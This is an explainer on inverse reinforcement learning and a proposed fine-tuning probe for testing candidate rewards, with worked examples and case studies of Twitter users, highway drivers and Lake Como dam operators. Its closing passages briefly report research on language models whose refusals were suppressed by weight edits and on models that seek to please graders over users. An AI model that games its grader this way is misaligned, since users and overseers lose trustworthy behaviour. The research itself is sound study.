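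More data can rule out chance as the reason no candidate reward fits exactly, but it can't show whether the agent has an unusual goal or is making a mistake. Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that one can always design a reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal, unless the agent contradicts itself. A residual that remains under every candidate reward therefore shows that the agent is suboptimal only if one assumes that its true reward is among the candidates.

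The answer $(0,\,1)$ may also be a sign of badly designed reward features, because it lies at a corner of the simplex, with all the weight on one feature. Likmeta and colleagues observed in their applications that badly designed features usually led to such extreme weights.

A residual of zero doesn't guarantee that the weights are right either. With two features and one policy parameter, any mean between 0 and 1 has an exact fit. An agent that aims for 1 but always falls short at 0.8 would get the weights $(0.2,\,0.8)$ and no residual. If several sets of weights fit, Likmeta and colleagues regard this as a symptom of bad features. They note that removing some features will always leave a single answer, but that answer can still be wrong.

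### Does a small residual mean a nearly optimal policy?

Since each training step is proportional to the gradient, GIRL returns the reward under which the next step would change the parameters least. The investigator can't tell from the size of that step how far the policy would move if training continued, or how much return it would gain.

Suppose two candidate rewards have returns $-100(\theta-a)^2$ and $-0.01(\theta-b)^2$. The observed policy is 0.01 from the first reward's optimum, $a$, and 10 from the second's, $b$.

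| Return | Distance from optimum | Size of gradient | Second derivative | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-100(\theta-a)^2$ | 0.01 | 2 | $-200$ | 0.01 |
| $-0.01(\theta-b)^2$ | 10 | 0.2 | $-0.02$ | 1 |

An investigator who chose between the two rewards by gradient size would pick the second, because its gradient is ten times smaller. Yet the policy is a thousand times further from the second reward's optimum and loses a hundred times more return. The gradients are misleading here because the first return has a steep, narrow peak, where even a tiny error produces a large gradient, while the second is nearly flat.

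Dividing by the curvature corrects this. For a policy with one parameter,

$$\text{distance}\approx\frac{|J'(\theta)|}{|J''(\theta)|},\qquad \text{return lost}\approx\frac{J'(\theta)^2}{2\,|J''(\theta)|}.$$

These give distances of $2/200=0.01$ and $0.2/0.02=10$, and losses of 0.01 and 1, all exact because both returns are quadratic. With several parameters, the Hessian $H$ replaces the second derivative. The step to the estimated optimum is $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta J$, and the estimated loss is $\tfrac12\nabla_\theta J^\top(-H)^{-1}\nabla_\theta J$. In the running example, every mixture on the simplex has a second derivative of $-2$, so dividing by its magnitude doesn't change which mixture is best, but it does turn the residual of 0.4 into 0.2, the distance from 1.2 to 1.

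The two corrected measures have different weaknesses. Multiplying a reward by ten leaves the distance unchanged but makes the loss ten times larger, so losses are comparable only between rewards on a common scale. The distance, like the uncorrected residual, depends on the units of the policy's parameters. In an earlier example with two policy parameters, GIRL gave the first feature a weight of 0.6. Measuring the second parameter in units a tenth as large would shrink its gradients tenfold and change the weight to about 0.698, without changing the policy's behaviour. Σ-GIRL avoids this because it compares the gradient with its noise, which shrinks by the same factor.

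Dividing by curvature fails when the return isn't close to quadratic between the policy and the optimum. For the earlier softmax policy that chooses the rewarded action only 0.1% of the time, the second derivative with respect to the difference in scores is about $+0.001$, so the return curves upwards and the computed step would move the policy away from the rewarded action. Dividing by curvature also fails if some parameters have no effect on the return, and like the gradient, it can't detect a better policy on a separate peak.

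In practice, curvature is most useful for small policies that are already close to an optimum. A policy with a million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries, and where the true curvature is small, dividing by a noisy estimate of it can greatly exaggerate the distance.

### What if the model of the agent is wrong?

Every IRL method assumes something about how an agent's reward leads to its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when this assumption is wrong. They describe a behavioural model as a function $f$ that takes a reward and returns a policy. The agent actually follows a different function, $g$. An algorithm that assumes $f$ observes the policy $g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward, and returns a reward $R_h$ that satisfies

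$$f(R_h)=g(R^*).$$

The model is robust to the error if $R_h$ is always equivalent to $R^*$. Two rewards can be called equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards are equivalent in this stricter sense exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes that cancel out in the average over next states.

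Their main lemma applies to any assumed model $f$ that would identify the reward up to equivalence if it were correct. Such a model is robust to a true model $g$ exactly when $g(R)=f(t(R))$ for some $t$ that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. For example, a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the value of the action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. If the agent has $\beta=2$ and the investigator assumes $\beta=1$, the agent looks like one with $\beta=1$ and twice the reward. Doubling a reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the investigator still infers an equivalent reward.

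This result treats every error as either harmless or harmful. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also measure how large an error is. They replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and changes that cancel out over next states. They then scale both results to length 1 and take half the distance between them. Two rewards that rank policies identically are 0 apart, and an informative reward and its negative are 1 apart. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the reward that IRL infers.

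For example, suppose an entropy-regularised agent, with the weight on its randomness bonus equal to 1, makes a single choice between two actions. If it takes the first 50.1% of the time, the first must be worth about 0.004 more than the second. If a slight unmodelled habit lowers this to 49.9%, the inferred preference reverses. A change of 0.2 percentage points in behaviour has then made the two inferred rewards as far apart as the measure allows.

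Skalse and Abate's results for particular models don't automatically carry over to the zero-gradient condition. Skalse and Abate study three standard models: optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and maximum causal entropy, which is the model with a randomness bonus. Only optimality is close to what GIRL assumes. They consider finite problems in which the agent can choose any policy, and their optimal agent chooses equally often among all its best actions, whereas GIRL requires only that the policy be stationary within a limited class. The lemma does apply if each reward has exactly one best policy in the class and the investigator looks for that policy. In the running example, $f$ is $\theta=\omega_2$, so a mild mistake causes only a mild error, and an agent that overshoots by 0.1 makes the inferred weight 0.1 too high.

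Their definition of robustness also requires that the assumed model could have produced every policy the agent might show. A residual gradient that sampling noise can't explain means this requirement isn't met. Their theory therefore covers wrong models that still fit the behaviour exactly. Such models are a serious problem for GIRL because they leave no residual gradient, beyond sampling noise, to show that the model is wrong.

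One such error is a mistake about which options the agent had. Suppose an agent wants to be near 1, but a faulty motor prevents its mean from going above 0.3. An investigator who doesn't know about the motor gets weights of $(0.7,\,0.3)$ and a residual of zero, although the correct weights are $(0,\,1)$. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes earlier work showing that this kind of mistake can be catastrophic. The investigator could try to learn the model of the agent along with the reward, but Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring the simplest combination of the two can't identify both from one dataset.

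Later work mostly concerns agents that are deliberately random. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes a wrong model of the agent's decisions from a family of functions too limited to represent the right answer. If the decision model is wrong, its method still has a well-defined answer, but that answer may not be the agent's reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an agent that is more or less random than the learner assumes. This agent acts as if its reward had been rescaled, and its loss of value is at most proportional to the square of the relative mismatch, so a 10% mismatch contributes a factor of 0.01 and a 50% mismatch a factor of 0.25. This bound doesn't apply to GIRL, whose condition has no such randomness setting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal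 Demonstrator* (2026) addresses suboptimal agents through the set of feasible rewards.

### Choosing the family of rewards

If the residual is large because the family of rewards is too narrow, the obvious remedy is to add features. To decide when to stop, the investigator can use the complexity penalty from *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*. For linear rewards, the method minimises

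$$\hat\epsilon+\frac{2L}{\sqrt M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,m_t\sum_{p=1}^{q}\Phi_p(k).$$

The first term, $\hat\epsilon$, is the average size of the estimated gradient over $M$ trajectories of $T$ steps. In the penalty, $m_t$ is the size of the largest score at step $t$, and $\Phi_p(k)$ is an upper limit on the size of feature $p$ at step $k$. The constant $L$ is 1 if the gradient is measured by its ordinary length. Each additional feature raises the penalty in proportion to how large its values can be, and quadrupling the number of trajectories halves the penalty. The method therefore tends to select a small family when there is little data and can select a larger one as data increases.

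The penalty comes from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a family can match random plus and minus signs. A family that can match random signs can also fit accidental details of the recordings. The paper proves that, with high probability, the selected reward's true risk is close to the best available trade-off between risk and complexity.

The paper tested the method on a linear-quadratic regulator with 50 steps per episode. The demonstrator's policy came from 60 episodes of policy gradient training. The candidate rewards formed five nested families. The first contained only linear terms in the state and action, and the next four added, in order, squares of the state, squares of the action, cubes of the state, and cubes of the action. The true reward contained squares of the state and action, so the third family was the smallest that included it.

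Over 50 runs with 1,000 trajectories each, the average gradient size fell until the third family and then changed little, while the penalty kept rising. Their sum was lowest on average for the third family, and the method rarely chose the first or second. This shows that the penalty can stop the search at the right point when the true reward is among the candidates. If none of the five families had contained the true reward, the method would still have chosen one of them.

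Another problem is that the paper's formula for $\hat\epsilon$ takes the length of each trajectory's gradient and then averages the lengths. GIRL averages the gradients over all trajectories before taking the length, which lets noise cancel. In the running example with $\theta=0.3$, the paper's average is smallest at $(1,\,0)$, even with unlimited data, although the correct weights are $(0.7,\,0.3)$. Subtracting each feature's average value as a baseline gives the correct answer, but the paper's formula for the gradient doesn't include a baseline. The paper reports that its estimated weights approached the true ones as the data grew, so the effect may have been small in its experiments, or the code may have averaged the gradients first.

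### Twitter users

In all these tests, the researchers chose the reward. The true reward is unknown when the recordings show people's everyday behavior, as in a study by Ramponi and colleagues of why Twitter users retweet some posts and not others. They selected 14 users and, from November 2018 to January 2019, collected 468,304 tweets from the 5,745 accounts those users followed.

In their model, a user sees one tweet at a time and decides whether to retweet it. The state consists of the tweet's popularity, the number of retweets among the last ten tweets the user saw, and the time since the user's last retweet. Popularity is the average of the tweet's like and retweet counts, divided by a typical value for the user's tweets. The reward uses the same three quantities, except that popularity counts only if the user retweets.

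Twitter's data didn't show which tweets users had read. The researchers assumed that users saw only tweets from accounts they followed, and saw each of these with a probability of 1%. The recordings are therefore partly simulated, and a tweet that a user never read could count as one they chose not to share.

They fitted a small neural network to each user's decisions and ran the version of Σ-GIRL that groups agents by reward, with three groups:

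| Group | Popularity | Number of retweets | Time since last retweet | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 4 |

Ramponi and colleagues describe the first group as standard users who like to retweet popular posts often, and the second as users who don't want to retweet too often. The third group tends to retweet everything popular. When the researchers inspected its accounts, they found a bot, a company and two HR managers.

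The method grouped these four accounts together without knowing what they were, which is encouraging. The interpretation of the weights is less convincing. The time feature increases with the time since the last retweet, so a positive weight should reward long gaps. This fits the description of the second group, but the first group also has a weight of 0.44 on this feature, which the researchers interpret as a wish to retweet often. They also describe the second group as reluctant to retweet, although it has the highest weight on the number of retweets. The descriptions match the groups' actual retweet rates better than they match the inferred rewards.

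Likmeta and colleagues present the same study again with sequences of 20 tweets instead of 10, but report identical weights. Either the longer sequences didn't change the weights to two decimal places, or one of the descriptions is wrong.

### Highway drivers

Likmeta and colleagues also studied ten people driving in a traffic simulator. Each drove 50 stretches of 40 seconds on a three-lane highway, which came to about five and a half hours across all ten drivers. An automatic controller handled speed and safe distances, so the driver only had to decide, ten times a second, whether to stay in lane, move left or move right. The state had 25 features, including the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars.

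There were three reward features, all of them penalties. The first applied whenever the driver could have moved to the right but hadn't. The second applied to each lane change. The third was larger the closer the car in front was, and zero if there was none. With four groups, the method found the following weights:

| Group | Free lane on the right | Lane changes | Car in front | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
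| 1 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1 |

According to Likmeta and colleagues, the first group drove best, keeping right and overtaking slow cars. The second group rarely used the right lane and tried to keep its speed up. The driver in the third group moved right whenever possible, and the driver in the fourth was more reluctant to change lanes.

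Some of these weights are hard to interpret. The controller slows the car when it gets too close to the one in front, so the third feature reflects both safety and speed. A weight of 0.91 could belong to a driver who wants to go fast or one who wants plenty of space. The driver in the third group has the kind of extreme weights that the researchers associate with bad features. If a driver always moves right immediately, the penalty for a free right lane is almost always zero, so its estimated gradient will be small whatever the driver's reasons. The weight of zero on lane changes in three groups may mean that the drivers didn't mind them, or that a negative weight would have fitted better but the simplex excluded it.

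The fitted policies may also have affected the result. Because lane changes were rare, Likmeta and colleagues gave them extra weight when fitting a neural network to each driver. The weighting helps the network predict lane changes, but unless they corrected for it afterwards, the network would also change lanes more often than the driver did. The scores in the gradient would then come from a policy that differs from the driver's.

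Allowing more than four groups of drivers produced new groups with weights close to those of existing ones, which suggests that four was enough. A policy cloned from one driver often predicted other drivers in the same group badly, so the groups weren't simply collections of people who drove the same way. Grouping the drivers by their average feature values gave different groups.

In the most informative check, the researchers used the simulator to train a new policy on each group's reward and compared its return with those of the human drivers. Drivers generally scored close to the trained policy under their own group's reward, while drivers from other groups scored badly. The gradient only shows how a policy compares with its near neighbours, so good performance against quite different policies is additional evidence for the reward. But in the second group, which contained half the drivers,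 the trained policy did worse than the people. The researchers attribute this to the training having failed, so they had no good estimate of the highest possible return for that group.

### The dam at Lake Como

In the third application, Likmeta and colleagues studied the decisions of dam operators on Lake Como in northern Italy, using daily records of water levels, inflows and releases from 1946 to 2010. The operators have to store enough water for farms downstream while keeping the lake low enough to avoid floods. Likmeta and colleagues fitted a policy whose average release was a linear function of the lake's level, the previous day's inflow, the current demand, and the releases on the previous two days.

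The three reward features represented flood risk, unmet demand for water, and drought risk, and their weights for the whole period were 0.47, 0.34 and 0.19 respectively. The researchers compared the historical record with a set of policies that another study had found by optimising the trade-off between floods and water supply. The actual operation was close to this set. It did very well on floods but left large water deficits, which agrees with the order of the weights.

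An operator's priorities can change over 65 years, so they also extended Σ-GIRL to find when this happened. The investigator chooses a number of periods, and the method infers a reward for every possible run of consecutive years, roughly 2,000 in this case. It then selects the division into periods that makes the recordings most likely. With five periods, the results included:

| Years | Floods | Demand | Drought |
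|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1988 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 1989–2002 | 0.94 | 0.00–0.06 | 0.00–0.06 |
| 2003–2010 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The two earlier periods, 1946–1949 and 1950–1959, also favoured flood control. Likmeta and colleagues link the change in 1989 to a record flood in 1987, and the change in 2003 to severe droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006. These are plausible reasons for an operator to change priorities, and the water records were the method's only source of information about them.

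However, the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The fit suggested four or five periods, and the researchers chose five because it was the easiest to interpret in light of known events, so those events can't independently confirm the choice. The researchers also ask why the fourth period begins in 1989 when the flood was in 1987. Floods and droughts also change inflows and water levels directly, so a policy fitted to those years may change even if the operator's priorities don't. A linear policy that approximates a more complicated rule will look different in wet and dry years.

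It is also unclear what the features measure. In the text, the flood and drought penalties depend on the lake's level, but in the printed formulas they depend only on the amount released. The formula for unmet demand is positive when the release exceeds demand, which would be a surplus. These may be misprints, but if the code used the same formulas, the weights would mean something different from their labels.

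### What would confirm an inferred reward?

In all three studies, the researchers found a reward and then looked for a story that explained it. With three features, researchers can usually find one, as the opposite interpretations of the Twitter time feature show. Likmeta and colleagues warn against using the method as a black box. They say a bad choice of states, actions or policies usually shows up as poor accuracy in behavioural cloning, but bad reward features are harder to detect, so the work needs close cooperation with experts in the field.

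A useful first check would be to test the method on drivers whose reward is known. One could train artificial drivers in the highway simulator on chosen reward weights, record them for as long as the human drivers were recorded, and run the whole procedure on the recordings, including fitting the neural networks. If the method didn't recover the chosen weights, we would have little reason to trust the weights it found for people. Success would show that the procedure works for optimal drivers, but people may not be optimal.

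To test whether the weights reflect more than chance, an investigator could infer them from half of a driver's trips and check whether they leave a smaller residual on the other half than other drivers' weights do. This test can't detect a habit or hidden limitation that affects both halves equally.

A stronger test would use the inferred reward to predict behaviour in a new situation. The investigator could infer a driver's reward on a three-lane road, train a policy on that reward for a two-lane road with slower traffic, and predict, before recording any driving there, how often the driver will change lanes. A correct prediction would support the inferred reward, particularly if a cloned policy and other drivers' rewards gave less accurate predictions.

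With people, one could also ask what their priorities were or look for written records from the time. For a trained policy, comparing the result with the known training reward is easier but inconclusive, because such policies sometimes learn a different goal. If the two differ, the method may be wrong, or it may have correctly identified what the policy learned, and it would again take a new situation to tell which.

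## How can fine-tuning a policy on a candidate reward test that reward?

GIRL only calculates where a first small step of training would take a policy. The fine-tuning probe carries out the training, usually well beyond the first step. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the candidate rewards on a common scale.
2. Copy the policy once for each candidate. Train each copy on its own candidate with the same algorithm, settings and number of steps, and repeat with several random seeds.
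3. Measure how far each copy's behaviour has moved from the original policy's.
4. Rank the candidates. The less a copy moves, the better its reward explains the policy.

Researchers have tried parts of this procedure on language models, but the calculations below come from the mathematics of the policy gradient, not from a published test of the probe.

How much movement counts as small depends on the problem. Pirotta and Restelli note the same about how small the gradient must be for a reliable answer. The investigator can find a threshold with two controls. A copy of the policy should move a long way when trained on rewards that the policy certainly doesn't optimise. A policy already trained to convergence on a known reward should barely move when trained on that reward again.

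### Measuring the movement

The simplest measure of how much fine-tuning changes a policy is the distance between the old and new parameters, but equal distances can mean very different changes in behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), which infers a reward from a learner's changing policy, warns that the norm of a network's weights is no substitute for the policy's distribution of actions. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), Glass, Tucker and colleagues edited the weights of language models to suppress a behaviour and then trained the models further. The behaviour often came back even though training had reversed less than 1% of the edit, so looking only at the edited part of the weights would have missed the change. *PoEM* (2026) compares models after reinforcement learning on different rewards. Their weight updates were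 nearly orthogonal, yet their behaviour moved along fewer directions than there were rewards. Two candidate rewards can therefore produce parameter updates that look unrelated but change behaviour in similar ways.

KL divergence measures the change in behaviour directly. The investigator fixes a set of states $S_0$, usually from the original policy's trajectories, and averages over it:

$$\bar D=\frac{1}{|S_0|}\sum_{s\in S_0}\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\theta'}(a|s)},$$

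where $\theta'$ are the parameters after training. Using the same states for every copy keeps the comparison fair, but it hides changes in places the original policy never went. Adding some states from the trained copies' own trajectories would reveal them.

The share of changed actions is easier to explain to an outsider but coarser. If it counts the states where the most likely action changes, a fall in that action's probability from 90% to 60% may not register, while a fall from 51% to 49% can count as a full change.

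The gain in return is the copy's return under the candidate reward minus the original policy's. Unlike KL divergence, it isn't affected by changes in behavior that make no difference to the reward, so the two measures are useful together. A large KL divergence is evidence against the candidate if the return also rises a lot, but if the return doesn't rise, the copy may only have drifted among equally good policies.

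### What one step of training does

For one small step, the investigator can calculate the KL divergence in advance. Plain policy gradient training changes the parameters by $\alpha g$, where $g$ is the policy gradient and $\alpha$ the step size. The KL divergence is zero when the parameters don't change, and it is never negative, so its slope at that point must be zero as well. For a small change $\delta$, what remains is the quadratic term $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, where

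$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)^\top\big]$$

is the Fisher information, averaged over the chosen states. It is large for parameters that strongly affect the action probabilities. Substituting $\delta=\alpha g$ gives

$$\bar D\approx\tfrac12\alpha^2\,g^\top F g.$$

In the running example, the policy draws a number from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.5, so $F=1/0.25=4$. With reward weights $(0,\,1)$, the gradient is 1.4, so a step of 0.1 moves the mean by 0.14. The KL divergence is $\tfrac12\cdot0.01\cdot1.4^2\cdot4=0.0392$. The table compares the four measures after one such step. In the table, the share of changed actions is the part of the old distribution that doesn't overlap with the new one.

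| Candidate | Change in the mean | KL divergence | Changed actions | Gain in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.7,\,0.3)$ | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| $(1,\,0)$ | $-0.06$ | 0.0072 | 4.8% | 0.032 |
| $(0,\,1)$ | $+0.14$ | 0.0392 | 11.1% | 0.176 |
| $(0,\,1)$, divided by ten | $+0.014$ | 0.00039 | 1.1% | 0.0019 |

The correct weights come first on every measure, but the measures differ in how strongly they separate the wrong weights. KL divergence grows with the square of the movement, so $(0,\,1)$ looks 5.4 times as bad as $(1,\,0)$ by that measure, but only 2.3 times as bad by the share of changed actions.

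Testing with a single exact step passes exactly the rewards that make GIRL's gradient zero, as long as the chosen states include every state the policy visits. If $g^\top Fg$ were zero with a non-zero $g$, a step along $g$ would change none of the policy's action probabilities in those states. The step couldn't raise the return, so $g$ couldn't be the gradient. The test therefore also wrongly passes the same rewards as GIRL, including constant rewards and rewards that the policy minimises.

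When no candidate fits exactly, the two methods can rank candidates differently. Suppose a policy has two parameters, and $F$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. One candidate has the gradient $(0.1,\,0)$ and another $(0,\,0.5)$. GIRL ranks the first higher because its gradient is shorter. One step of the probe ranks the second higher because $g^\top Fg$ is 0.25 for the second and 1 for the first. The first candidate's gradient is small, but it changes a parameter to which the policy is very sensitive.

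### Putting rewards on a common scale

Scaling a reward doesn't change which policy is optimal, as *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) notes, but it does change the result of a probe with a fixed number of steps. In the table, dividing the $(0,\,1)$ reward by ten cuts its KL divergence a hundredfold, to 0.00039, so that reward appears to explain the policy far better than $(1,\,0)$. That ranking is wrong, because the policy's mean is 0.7 from the optimum of $(0,\,1)$ and only 0.3 from the optimum of $(1,\,0)$.

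The correct weights still rank first, since rescaling a zero gradient leaves it at zero. With noisy gradients, their measured gradient would generally not be exactly zero, so a wrong reward with small enough values could rank above them.

One remedy is to divide each reward by its standard deviation, measured on the policy's own behaviour. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.46 for $(1,\,0)$ and 0.78 for $(0,\,1)$. After division, a step of 0.1 gives KL divergences of 0.033 and 0.064, whatever the rewards' original scale.

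Shaping can defeat this remedy. A shaping term adds to a reward's spread without changing its exact gradient, so a heavily shaped reward would seem to fit better after the division. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, provide a way to remove the shaping first. For a reward that depends on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$, they compute

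$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn independently from distributions that the investigator chooses. Raising the potential of a state changes the first term and the expectation by opposite amounts, so every shaped version of a reward gives the same $C(R)$. The investigator can then divide by the standard deviation of $C(R)$.

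Gleave and colleagues use this form to calculate a distance between rewards, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions. This distance could help to prune the list of candidates before the probe. If two candidates are a distance of zero apart on a set that covers all transitions, they have the same optimal policies in any environment with those states and actions, so only one needs testing. Gleave and colleagues recommend a broad set, such as transitions from random actions. A broad set also matters for the standard deviation, because a reward for something the policy never does doesn't vary on the policy's own trajectories, and dividing by a number close to zero would greatly magnify any noise.

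Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the dependence on the units of the policy's parameters. The natural gradient, $F^{-1}g$, does. A step along it gives a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\alpha^2g^\top F^{-1}g$, which is the same however one writes the policy. Combining the two corrections gives a measure with a simple meaning. For a policy that makes one decision in a single state, the gradient equals the covariance between the score and the reward, so

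$$\frac{g^\top F^{-1}g}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

is the share of the variation in reward that a linear regression on the scores would explain. In other words, it shows how closely reward follows the changes that the policy could make. It always lies between 0 and 1. In the example it is 0.42 for $(1,\,0)$, 0.80 for $(0,\,1)$ and 0 for the correct weights. For longer tasks, one can use the return and total score of each trajectory instead, although luck in the environment then adds to the variance and lowers the ratio.

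Dividing each reward by the length of its gradient is a poor choice for a short probe, because every wrong candidate then moves its copy equally far. In the example, the KL divergence after one step would be 0.02 for both. The copies differ only later, since the one trained on $(1,\,0)$ reaches its optimum after three steps and the other needs seven. If the true gradient is zero, the division also turns noise into a full-sized step.

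The most meaningful scale is the gain available. If the mean can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the observed policy forgoes 49% of the possible range of returns under $(0,\,1)$ and 9% under $(1,\,0)$. But measuring this requires knowing the best possible return for each candidate, which also makes the reward-grading method of Lazzati and colleagues demanding.

### Training for longer

If training continues until a copy converges, the scale of the reward doesn't matter, because the copy reaches the same optimum at any scale. With a step size of 0.1, the copy trained on $(1,\,0)$ covers 20% of its remaining distance at each step. The copy trained on the shrunken $(0,\,1)$ covers only 2%, but it has further to go, so it overtakes the first copy after 28 steps, which restores the correct ranking.

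Long runs also show how far the policy is from an optimum when curvature makes the gradient misleading. In the earlier example with the returns $-100(\theta-a)^2$ and $-0.01(\theta-b)^2$, the policy was 0.01 from the first peak and 10 from the second, but the second gradient was ten times smaller. With a step size of 0.005, the first copy reaches its peak in one step and stops. The second moves by about 0.001 per step and has gone further than the first after 11 steps. The probe can therefore rank the two distances correctly long before the second copy reaches its peak, since getting even halfway there would take about 6,900 steps.

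A fixed budget can still be too short. The earlier softmax policy picks the rewarded action only 0.1% of the time. If it were trained with exact gradients and a step size of 1 on the difference between the two scores, it would reach only 0.11% after 100 steps and would need about 1,000 steps to reach 50%. Someone who stopped at 100 steps would conclude that training had not changed the policy.

Longer runs are also noisier. Suppose the investigator trains a copy on the correct weights, $(0.7,\,0.3)$, and estimates each gradient from ten actions with the best baseline. Random errors keep moving the mean away from 0.3 and training on the reward keeps moving it back, so the mean never settles and the average KL divergence levels off at about 0.008. This is more than the 0.0072 from one exact step on the wrong weights, $(1,\,0)$. But after equally long runs the two sets of weights are easy to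 tell apart, because the copy trained on $(1,\,0)$ reaches 0.18. Using 100 actions per step would lower the noise to about 0.0008.

The outcome also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common choice for neural networks, divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so its first step is about equally large for every reward. A very short probe with Adam therefore has the same defect as dividing by the gradient's length. Other features of training can also change a policy or keep it from changing for reasons unrelated to its reward.

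*PoEM* combines policies already trained on a few rewards to predict what reinforcement learning on another reward would produce. Its predictions are reliable only if the new reward moves the policy in a direction that the existing policies cover. An investigator with dozens of related candidates might therefore train copies of the policy on only a few of them and predict the results for the rest.

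### Disturbing the policy first

The probe can distinguish more cases if the investigator disturbs the policy before training it. If the policy was at a maximum for the candidate reward, training should bring it back. If it was at a minimum, training should drive it further away, and if the reward makes every policy equally good, the disturbed policy should stay where it is.

In the running example, the investigator could raise the mean to 0.4 in one copy, lower it to 0.2 in another, and take one step of 0.1 in each:

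| Reward weights | From 0.4 | From 0.2 | Midpoint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.7,\,0.3)$ | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| $(-0.7,\,-0.3)$ | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| $(0,\,0)$ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| $(1,\,0)$ | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The original probe can't distinguish the first three rewards, because all of them leave an undisturbed policy at 0.3. With disturbance, only the correct weights keep the midpoint at 0.3 and shrink the gap, which was 0.2 before training. The last row shows why one copy isn't enough. The wrong weights $(1,\,0)$ bring the mean of the copy that starts at 0.4 closer to 0.3 than the correct weights do, but only because that copy is on its way to 0. The second copy moves away from 0.3, which shows that these weights are wrong.

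With several parameters, each pair of opposite disturbances tests one direction. If the disturbances are small, how the pair's midpoint moves reflects the gradient, and how the gap between the two changes reflects the curvature. This gives some of the same information as Metelli and colleagues' Hessian criterion without calculating the Hessian, but testing only a few random directions could miss a saddle.

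Large disturbances can also catch a false pass that no local test would find. In Bhandari and Russo's two-state problem, training leaves a policy that always goes left unchanged, even though always going right earns a much higher return. The return is lowest when the policy goes right about 32% of the time, so training would return a copy that goes right 10% of the time to always going left, but would take a copy that goes right half the time to always going right. If the original policy were the best in its class for the reward, training couldn't lead to a better one. Training might still settle on a different policy if several were equally good, so the investigator should also compare returns.

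If training on a candidate reward doesn't return a disturbed policy to its old behaviour, that is weak evidence against the reward. Glass and colleagues disturbed language models and trained them further, although they weren't trying to infer a reward. After an edit that suppressed refusals, training on example answers partly restored them, even though very few of the examples were refusals. Reinforcement learning left most of the edited models unchanged, although its reward model gave low scores to answers that complied with harmful requests. So a policy may fail to return within the training budget even when the reward favours its old behaviour. Glass and colleagues describe the reward signal as sparser than the one from example answers. The data and settings also differed, so the experiment doesn't show which method restores behaviour better.

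### Adaptation as evidence of a goal

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general form of the idea that adaptation reveals a goal. It defines an agent as something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects, and calls such adaptation a "test for goal-directed influence". In the paper's example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right and usually finds cheese on the right. If someone moves the cheese to the left and the mouse learns of the change, the mouse goes left instead.

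"Discovering Agents" also tests whether the mouse values its position for its own sake. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting its behaviour to how slippery the ice is, so it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. A reward-inference method could use the same test to separate a goal from the steps towards it, which a gradient in one environment often can't do.

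However, Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy is generally not an agent by this definition, because its parameters are frozen and it can't adapt. The agent is the system that includes the training process. This limits what the fine-tuning probe can show, because the investigator supplies the reward that the copy adapts to. The copy's new behaviour therefore reflects the candidate reward, and only the amount of change is informative about the old policy.

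Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what a model believes instead of rewarding it, to measure how far language models try to please whatever grades their answers. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward one style of code while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will write in different styles, so the measure is the difference in how often they use a given style. Training on the documents doesn't reward either style, so the direction of the change has to come from the model's own dispositions.

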